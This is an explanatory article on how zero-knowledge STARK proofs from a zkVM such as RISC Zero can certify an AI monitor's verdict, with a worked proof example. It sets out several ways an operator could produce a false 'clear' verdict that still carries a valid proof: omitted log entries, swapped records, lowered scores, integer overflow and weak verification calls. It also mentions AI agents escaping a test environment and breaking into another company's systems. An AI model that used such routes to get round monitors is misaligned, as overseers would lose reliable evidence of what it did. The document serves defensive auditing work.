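# Zero-knowledge STARK proofs of program execution in AI auditing: what they certify about a monitor's output

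## Monitors, verdicts and the tools for proving them

An AI monitor is a program that reads a log of what an AI system did and returns a verdict, such as "clear" or "violation". The log may list the files the system opened and the messages it sent, and for some systems it also includes the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Much of the log is free text, so a monitor often includes its own AI model to read it.

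A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, is software that runs an ordinary program and proves that the run was correct. One such system, RISC Zero, produces STARKs, which are short proofs of correct computation that rely on hash functions and need no secret setup. The operator of a monitor can use a zkVM to prove that a fixed program returned "clear" or "violation" for some input, without revealing the input. How much an outsider learns about the AI system from such a proof depends on what happened before that program started.

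### Who relies on the verdict

The company that built or deployed the AI system often also runs the monitor, while the people who rely on the verdict are outside the company. A customer may want to know that something is monitoring the agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) that answers her email. A regulator may need to know whether the company followed a rule, and an outside auditor needs evidence for a report. All of these people know that the company would prefer a verdict of "clear" to one of "violation".

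Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, consider a developer who advertises a guardrail (a filter that checks an agent's replies and tool calls) but skips it or runs an altered copy. The customer sees only the reply, so she cannot tell. A developer who misconfigures the guardrail by mistake leaves her in the same position. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe a provider that swaps the advertised model for another or makes up tool results. A customer who runs the agent on her own machine still has this problem, because the model calls and hosted tools run behind the provider's interface.

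The company often cannot hand over the record for a doubter to rerun the monitor, or has good reasons not to. The record of an agent's work contains other people's messages and personal details. It may also contain the company's instructions to the agent, which Jin and colleagues treat as proprietary knowledge. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) knew of no model provider that had made its logs of user interactions widely available, or even privacy-preserving metadata about them. They also note that when one firm builds a product on another firm's model, the logs may reveal how the product works.

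*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) describes legal situations that also have this problem, where checking a claim forces someone to disclose information they have reason to protect. For example, if a firm shows proprietary information to a negotiating partner, the deal may fail and the partner may use the information against the firm.

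A 2026 incident shows this problem in AI. OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Outside audits are meanwhile moving into law. The paper cites recent laws on audits and related assessments in New York City, California and the EU, and proposed US federal requirements for frontier AI companies.

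*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors get material such as incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs through secure channels. It cites the "clean rooms" used in corporate mergers, which are isolated environments where a few outsiders study confidential files. A clean room may well be enough for an auditor, but thousands of customers would still have to take the auditor's word, whereas they could check a publicly verifiable proof themselves.

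### One example and its four links

Take an agent that works for a company and performs three actions. It looks up a customer's file, sends part of the file to an outside service, and emails the result to somebody who should not have it. (Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, open with a similar case.) The monitor's model reads the record and scores the severity of the three actions as 2, 3 and 4. These scores are the observations. A verdict rule then adds them up:

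verdict = "violation" if s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≥ 8, otherwise "clear"

The total is 9, so applying the rule honestly gives the verdict "violation". The rule is deterministic, so the same scores always give the same verdict.

Four links connect what the agent did to the word that the customer receives:

event → record → monitor's input → observations → verdict

Any of them can break, and a break anywhere can turn "violation" into "clear".

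| Link | What should happen | One way to a false "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Event to record | Logging software writes down all three actions | The email never reaches the log, so the scores are 2 and 3 and the total is 5 |
| Record to monitor's input | The operator gives the monitor this record | The operator gives it the record of a quieter day |
| Input to observations | The model scores the actions 2, 3 and 4 | The model scores the email 2 instead of 4, and the total is 7 |
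| Observations to verdict | The rule compares 9 with 8 | The operator runs the rule with a threshold of 10 |

A proof may cover only the last link, from observations to verdict. Garden describes a monitor that works this way, from the company Mnemom, in *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment*. Such a proof would expose the operator who raised the threshold to 10, if the verifier knows which rule to expect. It would not reveal the missing email. The scores 2 and 3 add up to 5, which is below the threshold of 8, so the operator can make a valid proof that the rule returned "clear".

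### Hashes, commitments, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a hash that looks unrelated. A cryptographic hash function must also make it impractical to recover the data from its hash or to find two pieces of data with the same hash, called a collision. Collisions exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but finding one is supposed to take more computing than anybody has. An auditor who recorded the 32-byte hash of a log last month can therefore hash the log again today to check whether it has changed, even if it is many gigabytes long.

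A commitment fixes data without showing it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, compare it to a document in a sealed envelope: onlookers cannot read it, and the person who sealed it cannot swap it for another. The usual names for these two properties are "hiding" and "binding". A simple way to commit to a message m is to pick a long random value r and publish

c = H(r, m)

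where H is the hash function. To open the commitment, the committer reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c.

The random value prevents outsiders from working out the scores from the published hash. Suppose scores run from 1 to 5 and the operator published a hash of the scores 2, 3 and 4 alone. There are only 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible sets of scores, so an outsider could hash all of them in an instant and see which one matches. Hashing the scores together with 256 random bits makes that search infeasible.

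A commitment does not guarantee that its contents are true. Kroll and colleagues note that a committer can commit to nonsense or later refuse to open the commitment. Observers will then know that the committer misbehaved, but not what the commitment should have contained.

With a digital signature, the signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, describes a signature as certifying origin, meaning that the sender knew a certain key. If the operator signs the word "clear", the customer can later prove that the operator sent it, but the signature is equally valid if the right answer was "violation".

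Hashes and signatures can also protect the record itself. Kroll and colleagues point out that an ordinary log is a file like any other, so somebody with access can rewrite it to describe events that never happened. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so a later change to one entry breaks every link after it. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of agent records on a four-level scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed gave any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

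A Merkle tree does a similar job for a large collection, and makes it cheap to show that one item belongs to it. Say a log has four entries, e₁ to e₄, and the email is e₃. The operator hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₄, then hashes the results in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)  h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)  root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The operator publishes only the root. To show later that the email is in the log, the operator hands over e₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes h₃ from the email, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the published one. The other three entries stay hidden, though the same caution applies to data that is easy to guess. The saving grows with the log. For about a million entries, the verifier needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. However, the verifier cannot tell from the root whether the operator left out an entry before building the tree.

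### "Succinct", "argument" and "zero knowledge"

The simplest way to check a computation is to repeat it, but that takes as long as the original run and requires all the inputs. A succinct proof is short, and checking it takes little time compared with a long computation. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute contrasts succinct systems with MPC-in-the-Head, whose proof sizes and checking times grow in proportion to the computation. Succinctness saves time when a program runs for millions of steps, but not for the three-score rule, because adding 2, 3 and 4 is quicker than checking any proof. The reason to prove that rule is privacy.

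STARK stands for "scalable transparent argument of knowledge". An argument is a slightly weaker kind of proof. It protects the verifier only against provers with realistic computing power, whereas a proof in the strict sense protects even against a prover with unlimited computing power. STARKs need this limit because they rely on hash functions, and a prover who could find hash collisions at will could cheat. People usually call both kinds proofs.

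The proof also needs to be "of knowledge" because everybody already knows that three scores totaling 8 or more exist, so proving only their existence would be useless. A more useful proof shows that the operator knows three scores and a random value r that open the published commitment c, and that the rule returns "violation" for those scores.

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Cryptographers make this precise with a simulator, an imaginary program that does not have the private input. If the simulator can produce something that the verifier cannot tell apart from the real exchange, the real exchange cannot have revealed the private input. In the example, the verifier learns that the scores total at least 8, but not that the total is 9 or whether the scores were 2, 3 and 4 or three 3s. Zero knowledge does not hide anything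 that the program outputs, including the verdict. RISC Zero uses the term "guest program" for the program whose run it proves, and "receipt" for the public output together with the proof.

Zero knowledge and succinctness are separate properties. Gabbay treats zero knowledge as an optional addition to a succinct proof, for cases where the verifier should not see the private data.

### The earlier work on accountable algorithms

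The idea of proving that somebody followed a hidden decision procedure predates AI agents. Joshua Kroll introduced the approach in a 2015 dissertation at Princeton, and the law-review article *Accountable Algorithms* then developed it for lawyers. The article covers decisions that governments and companies make by computer, such as whom to audit for taxes or who gets a visa or a loan.

Many legal scholars wanted agencies to publish their source code. Kroll and colleagues thought this would often fail. Even experts struggle to predict a program's behavior from its code, and tax cheats could use a published audit rule to avoid audits. A person who lost out could still wonder whether the agency had used the published rule in her case.

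They proposed three commitments instead: A to the decision policy, B to the input data and C to the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the policy in A, applied to the data in B, gives the outcome in C. The agency publishes commitment A well in advance, perhaps in a newspaper or the Federal Register, so that it cannot tailor the policy to a person afterwards. If somebody challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to open the commitments. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies similar tools to government access to encrypted data, where the rules for access may be secret.

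The scheme applies almost unchanged to the three-score example, where A is the verdict rule, B is the scores and C is the verdict. Kroll and colleagues called their goal procedural regularity, meaning that a body announces its rules and applies them consistently. They warned that a regular procedure can still be bad policy.

The worked example of the US diversity visa lottery carries over less well to a monitor's input. A visa applicant knows what she wrote on her form, so she could check that the agency had committed to the right data if it gave her the opening key. With a monitor, the operator often holds the only copy of the record.

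## How a STARK proves that a program ran correctly

A STARK proof starts from a table of everything the machine did during a run. The prover, who makes the proof, turns the table into polynomials, and the verifier, who checks the proof, tests them at random points. In the running example, the monitor's operator is the prover and the customer is the verifier. The three-score rule is small enough that the main calculation fits on a sheet of paper. The calculation follows roughly the same order as RISC Zero's *STARK by Hand*, which uses a Fibonacci sequence modulo 97, but with smaller numbers.

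### The execution trace

An execution trace is a table that records a machine's full state at each step of a run, with one row per step and one column for each part of the state. For a real processor, the columns include the registers (small storage slots) and the address of the next instruction. The three-score rule needs only two columns, one for the running total and one for the score to add next.

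| Step | Point | Running total | Score to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 | 0 |

The last score is 0 because nothing is left to add. The points label the rows, and the polynomials below use them instead of the step numbers.

The operator could send this table to the customer, who would check each row. Wong begins an explanation of STARKs with this naive method, which reveals all the scores and, for a long run, requires a huge table. The remaining steps let the customer check the whole table after seeing only a few numbers derived from it.

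### Turning the machine's rules into equations

A constraint is an equation that every correct trace satisfies. The main constraint for the three-score rule is

next total − current total − current score = 0

and it must hold on the first three rows. A second constraint makes the first total 0.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The example uses the numbers 0 to 16 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. So 9 + 10 gives 2, and −3 is the same as 14. Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves 1.

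Numbers that wrap around have no natural order, so "is the total at least 8?" takes a little more work. Bruestle and Gafni (2023), in *RISC Zero zkVM*, give the constraint k(k − 1) = 0 as an example, which holds only if k is 0 or 1. To prove "violation", the operator can write

total − 8 = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂

and apply that constraint to each b. The right-hand side can be anything from 0 to 7, which is enough because three scores of at most 5 never add up to more than 15. A total of 9 gives 1, so b₀ is 1 and the others are 0. A total of 5 gives −3, or 14, and no choice of the three bits produces that.

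Programmers once had to write such equations by hand for each new program. As *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) explains, a zkVM avoids this by encoding a processor. Its equations describe a fixed set of machine instructions, usually a version of the open standard RISC-V, so they work for any program that compiles to those instructions. The same rules apply on row after row, which Wong gives as a reason people like to build zkVMs with STARKs.

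RISC Zero checks thousands of constraints. Different steps need different rules, so some columns act as switches. If s is a switch and the rule is a + b − c = 0, the zkVM checks

s(a + b − c) = 0

which holds automatically when s is 0. Memory is harder, because a program may read a value that it wrote a million steps earlier. RISC Zero therefore records memory operations twice, once in the order they happened and once sorted by memory address and then by time. In the sorted copy, a read sits next to the last write to the same address, so a rule about neighboring rows can compare them. Further columns prove that the two copies contain the same entries.

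Processor arithmetic also has to be expressed in the field's arithmetic, which wraps around at a prime number instead of at 2³², as 32-bit addition does. The usual solution, described in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026), is to split each 32-bit value into bytes and check that each byte is in range. A missing check can let a prover fake a run, so bugs of this kind affect how far the proof system can be trusted.

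### From the table to polynomials

The four points are the powers of 4 modulo 17, which are 1, 4, 16 and 13 (the remainder when 64 is divided by 17). Multiplying a row's point by 4 gives the next row's point. Multiplying the last point by 4 gives the first again, because 4 × 13 = 52, which has remainder 1.

Exactly one polynomial of degree 3 or less passes through any four such values. For the running totals 0, 2, 5, 9 and the scores 2, 3, 4, 0, these polynomials are

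T(x) = 4 + 10x + 7x² + 13x³

S(x) = 15 + 5x + 5x² + 11x³

For example, T(4) = 4 + 40 + 112 + 832 = 988, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17, matching the total in the second row.

Since multiplying by 4 moves down one row, T(4x) is the next total whenever T(x) is the current one. The addition rule therefore becomes a statement about a single polynomial, C(x) = T(4x) − T(x) − S(x), which must be zero at 1, 4 and 16. Working it out gives

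T(4x) = 4 + 6x + 10x² + 16x³

C(x) = 2 + 8x + 15x² + 9x³ = 9(x − 1)(x − 4)(x − 16)

A polynomial is zero at a point a exactly when x − a divides it without remainder. The rule holds on all three rows, so C(x) is divisible by

Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 4)(x − 16)

and the quotient is the constant 9. Z leaves out the point 13 because the rule does not apply to the last row, where the "next" total would be the 0 at the top of the table.

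Now suppose the operator wants a "clear" and changes the final total from 9 to 5, but keeps the scores. The totals 0, 2, 5, 5 give new polynomials, marked here with a star:

T\*(x) = 3 + 6x + 8x²

C\*(x) = T\*(4x) − T\*(x) − S(x) = 2 + 13x + 13x² + 6x³

C\* is still zero at 1 and 4, because the first two additions are correct. At 16 it equals 13, which is −4 modulo 17: the total should have gone up by 4 and did not. Dividing C\* by Z gives 6 with a remainder of 3x² + 2x + 12, so the division fails. (If the operator also changed the last score to 0, the table would be consistent again and the division would work. Why a proof cannot catch this is a matter for a later section.)

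For a real program, the prover has thousands of polynomials like C, one for each constraint. RISC Zero combines them into one by multiplying them by successive powers of a random number α and adding up the results:

C(x) = C₀(x) + αC₁(x) + α²C₂(x) + …

If every constraint holds, the sum is divisible too. If any constraint fails, the sum is divisible for only a few values of α, and the prover does not know α when filling in the table.

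### Committing to the polynomials

The verifier's tests work only if the operator cannot change the polynomials after learning the tests. So the operator first evaluates the polynomials at a larger set of points and puts the values into a Merkle tree. In the example, these points could be 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12 and 14, where T takes the values 6, 1, 13, 14, 0, 6, 0 and 9. The operator sends the verifier the tree's root and can later reveal single values and prove that they are in the tree.

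Reed–Solomon encoding, named after an error-correcting code, writes a table with more values than it needs, so that one false cell changes many values. Here the true table and the changed one differ in a single cell, but T and T\* differ at all eight new points, because two different polynomials of degree 3 or less agree at no more than three points, and these two already agree at 1, 4 and 16. RISC Zero uses four times as many points as the table has rows, so any two different columns agree on at most a quarter of them. A verifier who checks a random point is therefore likely to see a difference.

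None of the eight points labels a row, so no opened value is a running total, but anyone who saw four values of T could work out the whole polynomial and read off the totals. To keep the table secret, RISC Zero adds rows of random numbers to the end and switches off the rules for those rows. The few values the verifier sees then reveal nothing about the real rows. The modulo-17 example leaves out this padding to keep the polynomials short.

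### Why a random test catches a false polynomial

The operator also commits to the quotient C(x)/Z(x). Both sides know that it must be a constant here, because C has degree 3 at most and Z has degree 3. These are its values at the eight points, for the honest table and for the changed one:

| Point | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest totals | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
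| Final total changed to 5 | 11 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 13 |

An operator with the changed table has two options. One is to commit to the second row of values, which come from dividing point by point. These values are not constant, and no polynomial of degree 3 or less passes through more than four of them. The FRI protocol, described below, is designed to detect this.

The other option is to commit to a proper constant and hope that nobody notices that it is wrong. To catch this, the customer picks a random point z and checks whether

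C(z) = V(z) × Z(z)

where V is the quotient the operator committed to. Suppose z is 2. The honest operator reports T(2) = 3, T(8) = 14 and S(2) = 14, where 8 is the point one row after 2. The customer calculates 14 − 3 − 14 = −3, which is 14, for the left side. On the right, Z(2) is 11 and 9 × 11 = 99 also leaves 14. With the changed table, the left side comes to 9 and the test fails.

Some wrong polynomials pass by chance. If the operator changes the total and keeps 9 as the quotient, the two sides agree at z = 0 and disagree at the other 12 points outside the table. Any other constant quotient V would also pass at no more than one of those 13 points. This is because C\*(x) − V × Z(x) has degree at most 3, so it has at most three zeros, and two of them are at the points 1 and 4.

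The customer chooses z only after the operator has sent the Merkle roots, because an operator who knew in advance that z would be 3 could commit to the constant 11, the value under 3 in the table, and pass.

The operator's reported values also need checking, because 2 and 8 are not among the eight committed points. RISC Zero checks them with a method called DEEP, which uses division again. If T(2) is 3, then x − 2 divides T(x) − 3 without remainder. With any other reported value, the division would leave a remainder, and the result would not be a polynomial of low degree. The original STARK protocol made its comparisons at several committed points. According to RISC Zero, one comparison is enough if the test point is outside the committed points.

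### Why 17 numbers are too few

A one-in-13 chance of getting away with a false verdict is far too high. Totals in such a small field also wrap around at 17. If an agent performed four actions with scores 5, 5, 5 and 2, the total would be 17, which is 0 in this field, so an operator could prove "clear" even with honest scores. The field also has only 16 nonzero numbers, too few to label the rows of a program that runs for a million steps.

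RISC Zero does its arithmetic modulo 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1, or 2,013,265,921, in a field known as Baby Bear. If the random challenges came from only these two billion numbers, a false claim would be too likely to pass by chance, so they come from a larger field. Each element of the larger field consists of four Baby Bear numbers, which makes about 1.6 × 10³⁷ elements. A false polynomial of degree five million has at most five million zeros, so the chance of hitting one at random is at most about 1 in 3 × 10³⁰. This is the chance for one test, and the security of the whole system also depends on its other steps.

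### FRI: showing that the data has low degree

All of this assumes that the committed values come from low-degree polynomials, but a prover could put any numbers into a Merkle tree. FRI (Fast Reed–Solomon Interactive Oracle Proof of Proximity) lets the verifier check the degree from a small sample instead of reading every value.

It works by folding a polynomial into one with half as many coefficients. Take T as an example and separate the even powers of x from the odd ones:

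T(x) = (4 + 7x²) + x(10 + 13x²)

The customer sends a random number, say 2. The operator writes y for x² and adds the even part to 2 times the odd part:

F(y) = (4 + 7y) + 2(10 + 13y) = 7 + 16y

The operator commits to the values of F at the squares of the eight points. There are only four squares (9, 8, 2 and 15), because x and −x have the same square. If the next random number is 5, the second fold gives 7 + 5 × 16 = 87, which is 2 modulo 17. The two folds have reduced four coefficients to two and then to one, which the operator reveals.

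The customer then checks that the operator folded honestly. Suppose the customer picks the point 3. The operator opens T(3) = 6 and T(14) = 9, since 14 is −3. From these two values the customer can work out both parts:

even part = (6 + 9)/2 = 16

odd part = (6 − 9)/(2 × 3) = 8

Then 16 + 2 × 8 = 32, which is 15 modulo 17 and matches the committed F(9). The customer repeats the check on the second fold, using F(9) = 15 and F(8) = 16, and gets the constant 2.

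If the original values are not close to a low-degree polynomial, folding them with a random number almost never brings them closer to such a polynomial. The last round must produce a polynomial short enough for the customer to see in full, so a dishonest operator has to misreport a fold in some round. Checks at random points detect this with high probability.

FRI establishes only that the values are close to a low-degree polynomial. A prover who corrupted one value in a million would probably pass, because the queries would miss it. This does not help the prover cheat, since the remaining values still determine the polynomial, which must satisfy the rules.

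In RISC Zero, the prover mixes all the polynomials into one, so that a single run of FRI covers them. Each fold divides the number of coefficients by 16 instead of 2, and folding stops once 256 remain, so a table with about a million rows (2²⁰) needs three folds. The verifier then makes 50 queries. RISC Zero roughly estimates that one query catches a cheating prover three times out of four, so all 50 would miss with probability (1/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. The company calls this estimate a substantial simplification of its security analysis.

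### Fiat–Shamir: removing the conversation

In the exchange described so far, the customer must send random numbers at several points. That would be impractical for a monitor with thousands of customers, and anyone who did not take part would have no reason to believe a copy of the exchange.

The Fiat–Shamir method replaces each of the verifier's random challenges with a hash of the commitments the prover has made so far. In RISC Zero's *Proof System Sequence Diagram and Spec*, the Merkle roots of the main trace columns determine the random numbers for the memory check. After the prover commits to the memory-check columns, the roots so far determine α, which is used to combine the constraints. The root for the quotient then helps determine the test point z, and more hashes supply the random numbers for FRI.

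Anyone can recompute these hashes to check that the prover used the right challenges. Changing one cell of the table changes the root and therefore the challenges. The method assumes that the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers that the prover cannot predict or control.

Deriving the challenge from a hash gives a cheating prover one new advantage, the chance to keep trying. A live customer would see a failed attempt, but with hashes the operator can change some random padding, compute a new challenge in private, and publish only an attempt that works. Against the modulo-17 test, this would take about 13 attempts on average. The chance of success per attempt therefore has to be so small that no realistic amount of computing would be enough to find one that works.

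The resulting proof is a file containing the Merkle roots, the reported values and the opened samples, which RISC Zero calls the seal. Anyone can check it at any time without contacting the operator, and Bruestle and Gafni say that checking takes milliseconds.

### RISC Zero's pipeline: segments and recursion

The operator compiles the verdict rule to RISC-V instructions and runs it in the zkVM, which records the trace. A long run produces a trace too large to prove in one piece. In an April datasheet, RISC Zero (2023) reported that a run of about 32,000 processor cycles needed 234 MB of memory on an M1 MacBook, and a run of about two million needed 15 GB. Memory use doubled each time the number of cycles doubled.

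RISC Zero cuts a long run into segments and proves each one separately. Anoma's *RISC Zero proving system* notes that this caps memory use, but proving time still grows with the length of the program. RISC Zero's *FAQ* mentions proofs of runs with more than four billion cycles.

The segments leave the verifier with a pile of proofs. To merge them, RISC Zero uses recursion, which means proving that one has checked another proof. Checking a STARK is itself a computation, so a prover can run that check and make a STARK of it. RISC Zero's *Recursive Proving* describes the process for version 3.0 of the software:

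1. The RISC-V circuit proves each segment. (A circuit is a fixed set of constraints for one kind of computation.)
2. A program called "lift" checks a segment's proof inside a second circuit, the recursion circuit, and outputs a new proof that takes the same time to check however long the segment was.
3. A program called "join" checks two such proofs and outputs one. Eight segments become four proofs, then two, then one.
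4. If the operator wants an even smaller proof, a program called "identity_p254" proves the result again with a hash function that suits the last step. A third circuit then turns it into a Groth16 proof.

A join must also make sure that the second segment starts in the state where the first one ended. Otherwise a prover could splice together pieces of different runs.

The single STARK after the joins is about 200 kB, however long the run. Groth16, an older kind of proof, is much shorter but needs a setup with secret random values, which a STARK does not. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) reports that, for its small test programs, a SNARK (the family of short proofs that includes Groth16) took up 384 bytes and a STARK 68,564.

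RISC Zero offers the conversion mainly for blockchains, where programs check proofs on-chain and every byte costs money. An auditor who checks a monitor's verdict on a laptop can easily handle a 200 kB proof and has little reason to convert it. RISC Zero's *Proof System Overview* also lists a "fake" receipt, which contains no proof and is for use during development.

Other zkVMs use the same general design. In *zkVM architecture whitepaper details*, the Ethereum Foundation asked zkVM teams to document their systems by May 2026, including an overview of segmentation and recursion.

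### Proving times and proof sizes

Proving a run takes far longer than the run itself. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) measured this by compiling 200 randomly generated C programs inside the RISC Zero 3.0.0 zkVM, on a desktop computer with two older graphics cards (GPUs). Compiling took a median of 78.91 seconds with a proof and 0.0092 seconds without one, a slowdown of more than 8,000 times.

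Proving time depends heavily on the program. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) ran 58 benchmark programs on what are now old versions of two competing zkVMs, RISC Zero (1.2.3) and Succinct's SP1 (4.1.1). Without compiler optimizations, proving took from 0.53 to 2,071 seconds on RISC Zero and from 0.38 to 206 seconds on SP1.

Most of the recent figures on proving time and cost concern Ethereum, a public blockchain that adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Developers compete to prove each block before the next one arrives. On Ethproofs (2025), a website that tracks these proofs, the average time fell from 16 minutes 44 seconds in January 2025 to 15.9 seconds in December, and the average cost fell from $1.69 to under 4 cents. The site's review also reports a fivefold fall in latency, much smaller than these times imply, so the January and December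 averages probably do not measure the same thing.

In May 2025, The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* covered Succinct's first real-time Ethereum proving result, which took 200 GPUs. Later that year, Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* claimed that 16 newer GPUs could prove 99.7% of blocks in under 12 seconds. *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026) and *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reported that another zkVM, OpenVM, has since become faster.

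| Date | zkVM | Hardware | Average time per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 200 RTX 4090 GPUs | 10.3 s |
| April 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 16 RTX 5090 GPUs | 4.4 s |
| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 16 RTX 5090 GPUs | 2.4 s |
| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 RTX 5090 GPUs | 5.0 s |

OpenVM's proofs are smaller than 300 kB. The July version is a preview, and its developers advise against using it in production. RISC Zero's *Making real time proving accessible* projects that the company's own system would take about 9.25 seconds to prove a block on hardware costing around $120,000.

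All the figures in the table come from the developers, who chose their own test blocks and hardware. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026) complain in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* that published benchmarks often compare different workloads, kinds of proof and hardware, which makes the results hard to interpret. Averages can also hide slow cases, so the Ethereum Foundation's *Benchmarking zkVMs* aims to test worst-case blocks.

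Proving a verdict rule takes much less computation than proving an Ethereum block. In RISC Zero's 2023 datasheet, an M1 MacBook proved a 32,000-cycle run in 1.38 seconds and produced a 201 kB proof. Adding three scores and comparing the total with 8 would probably fit into a run of that size, so an operator could practically prove every verdict as long as the program only applies the rule. Using the zkVM to run the AI model that produces the scores would take vastly more cycles.

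## What a valid receipt states

A receipt consists of the journal, which is the output that the guest program made public, and the seal, which is the proof. If the seal is valid, the verifier can rely on this statement:

There exists a private input w such that the program with image ID I, run on w, ended normally with journal J.

The image ID is a hash-based identifier of the guest program. A security firm's blog post, OtterSec's *Unfaithful claims*, gives a general formula for zkVM proofs:

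∃ T : VM(P, X, T) → Y

Here P is the program, X the public input, Y the public output and T the private trace of the run. RISC Zero's statement has no X because programmers cannot yet fill the public input field in the source file that defines the statement, *risc0_zkvm/claim/receipt.rs* (2025). Everything the program reads therefore belongs to w, and the verifier learns about it only through the journal.

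"There exists" is the phrase most likely to mislead. A valid receipt for "clear" shows a customer only that some input leads to "clear", and the operator chose the input. She may wrongly conclude that the monitor read yesterday's record and found nothing wrong. RISC Zero describes the journal as the correct output for "some valid execution" of the program. Since a STARK is an argument of knowledge, the operator must actually have such an input, but could have made up three low scores to get one.

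### How data gets in and out

The host is the machine, controlled by the prover, that starts the zkVM and passes data to the guest program. The guest cannot open files, query a database or connect to the internet, so the host does this for it. Sigma Prime's *SP1 and zkVMs*, a guide for security auditors, recommends treating everything from the host as untrusted. However, the host cannot change the program itself. RISC Zero lets the host write to its part of the guest's memory only once, so it cannot overwrite neighboring memory with its own instructions.

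The proof covers only what happens inside the guest program. If the host adds up the scores and passes the total to the guest, the receipt proves that the program compared a number with 8, but not that the number was the sum of three scores. Sigma Prime gives the example of a host that checks whether a user has enough money before requesting a proof. A dishonest host can skip that check, so the check belongs in the guest program.

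The guest program can also reject impossible inputs. In Rust, the language RISC Zero recommends, a 32-bit number may wrap around to 0 after 4,294,967,295, depending on the compiler settings. If the program adds the scores without checking their size, the operator could enter 2, 3 and 4,294,967,295. The total wraps around to 4, and the verdict is "clear". Requiring each score to be between 1 and 5 prevents this, but the operator can still enter false scores within that range, such as 1, 1 and 1.

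The guest program makes data public by calling `env::commit()`, which adds the data to the journal. Changing the journal afterwards invalidates the receipt.

### Exit codes and assumptions

"Ended normally" means that the guest program halted with exit code 0. According to RISC Zero's *Crate risc0_ethereum_contracts*, the zkVM controls the part of the exit code that shows whether the program halted, paused or only reached the end of a segment. The guest program chooses the rest, such as 0 for success or 1 for an error.

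The exit code matters if a program writes to the journal before it has finished its checks. For example, a guest program might write "clear", then find a score out of range and stop with exit code 1. The operator can still prove that this run took place, and its journal contains "clear".

A guest program can also rely on other receipts. For example, to prove that all 30 daily verdicts in a month were "clear", an operator can run a summary program that calls `env::verify()` for each daily receipt. RISC Zero adds each call to a list of assumptions, so the summary receipt proves only that if the 30 daily statements are true, the summary program ended with journal J. The prover removes each assumption by supplying the receipt that proves it. While any assumptions remain, the verifier cannot trust that the journal came from a genuine run.

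### What the verifier has to check

The `verify()` function in RISC Zero's *risc0_zkvm/receipt.rs* (2025) first checks the seal. It then builds the statement that the verifier expects, using the image ID that the verifier supplies, a hash of the journal, exit code 0 and an empty list of assumptions. If the seal proves a different statement, verification fails.

RISC Zero also offers a weaker function, `verify_integrity_with_context()`, which is easy to misuse. It checks that the seal matches the journal, but it accepts runs that ended in an error and does not check which program ran. An operator could write a one-line program that always outputs "clear", and its receipt would pass.

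The verifier must know the right image ID beforehand, because the receipt does not contain the program. RISC Zero's *Receipts 101* suggests that the verifier compute the ID or get it through a trusted channel. A customer who copies the ID from the operator's email learns only that the operator ran a program of the operator's choice.

A third party can also vouch for the program. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kiesel and Heiss, 2025) uses RISC Zero to let a supplier prove its carbon emissions figures to a car manufacturer without revealing its business data. A certification agency audits the supplier's guest program and gives the manufacturer the key for checking the proofs, so the manufacturer never needs to see the program. The agency repeats the audit whenever the supplier changes its method. An auditor could do the same for a monitor's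 verdict rule.

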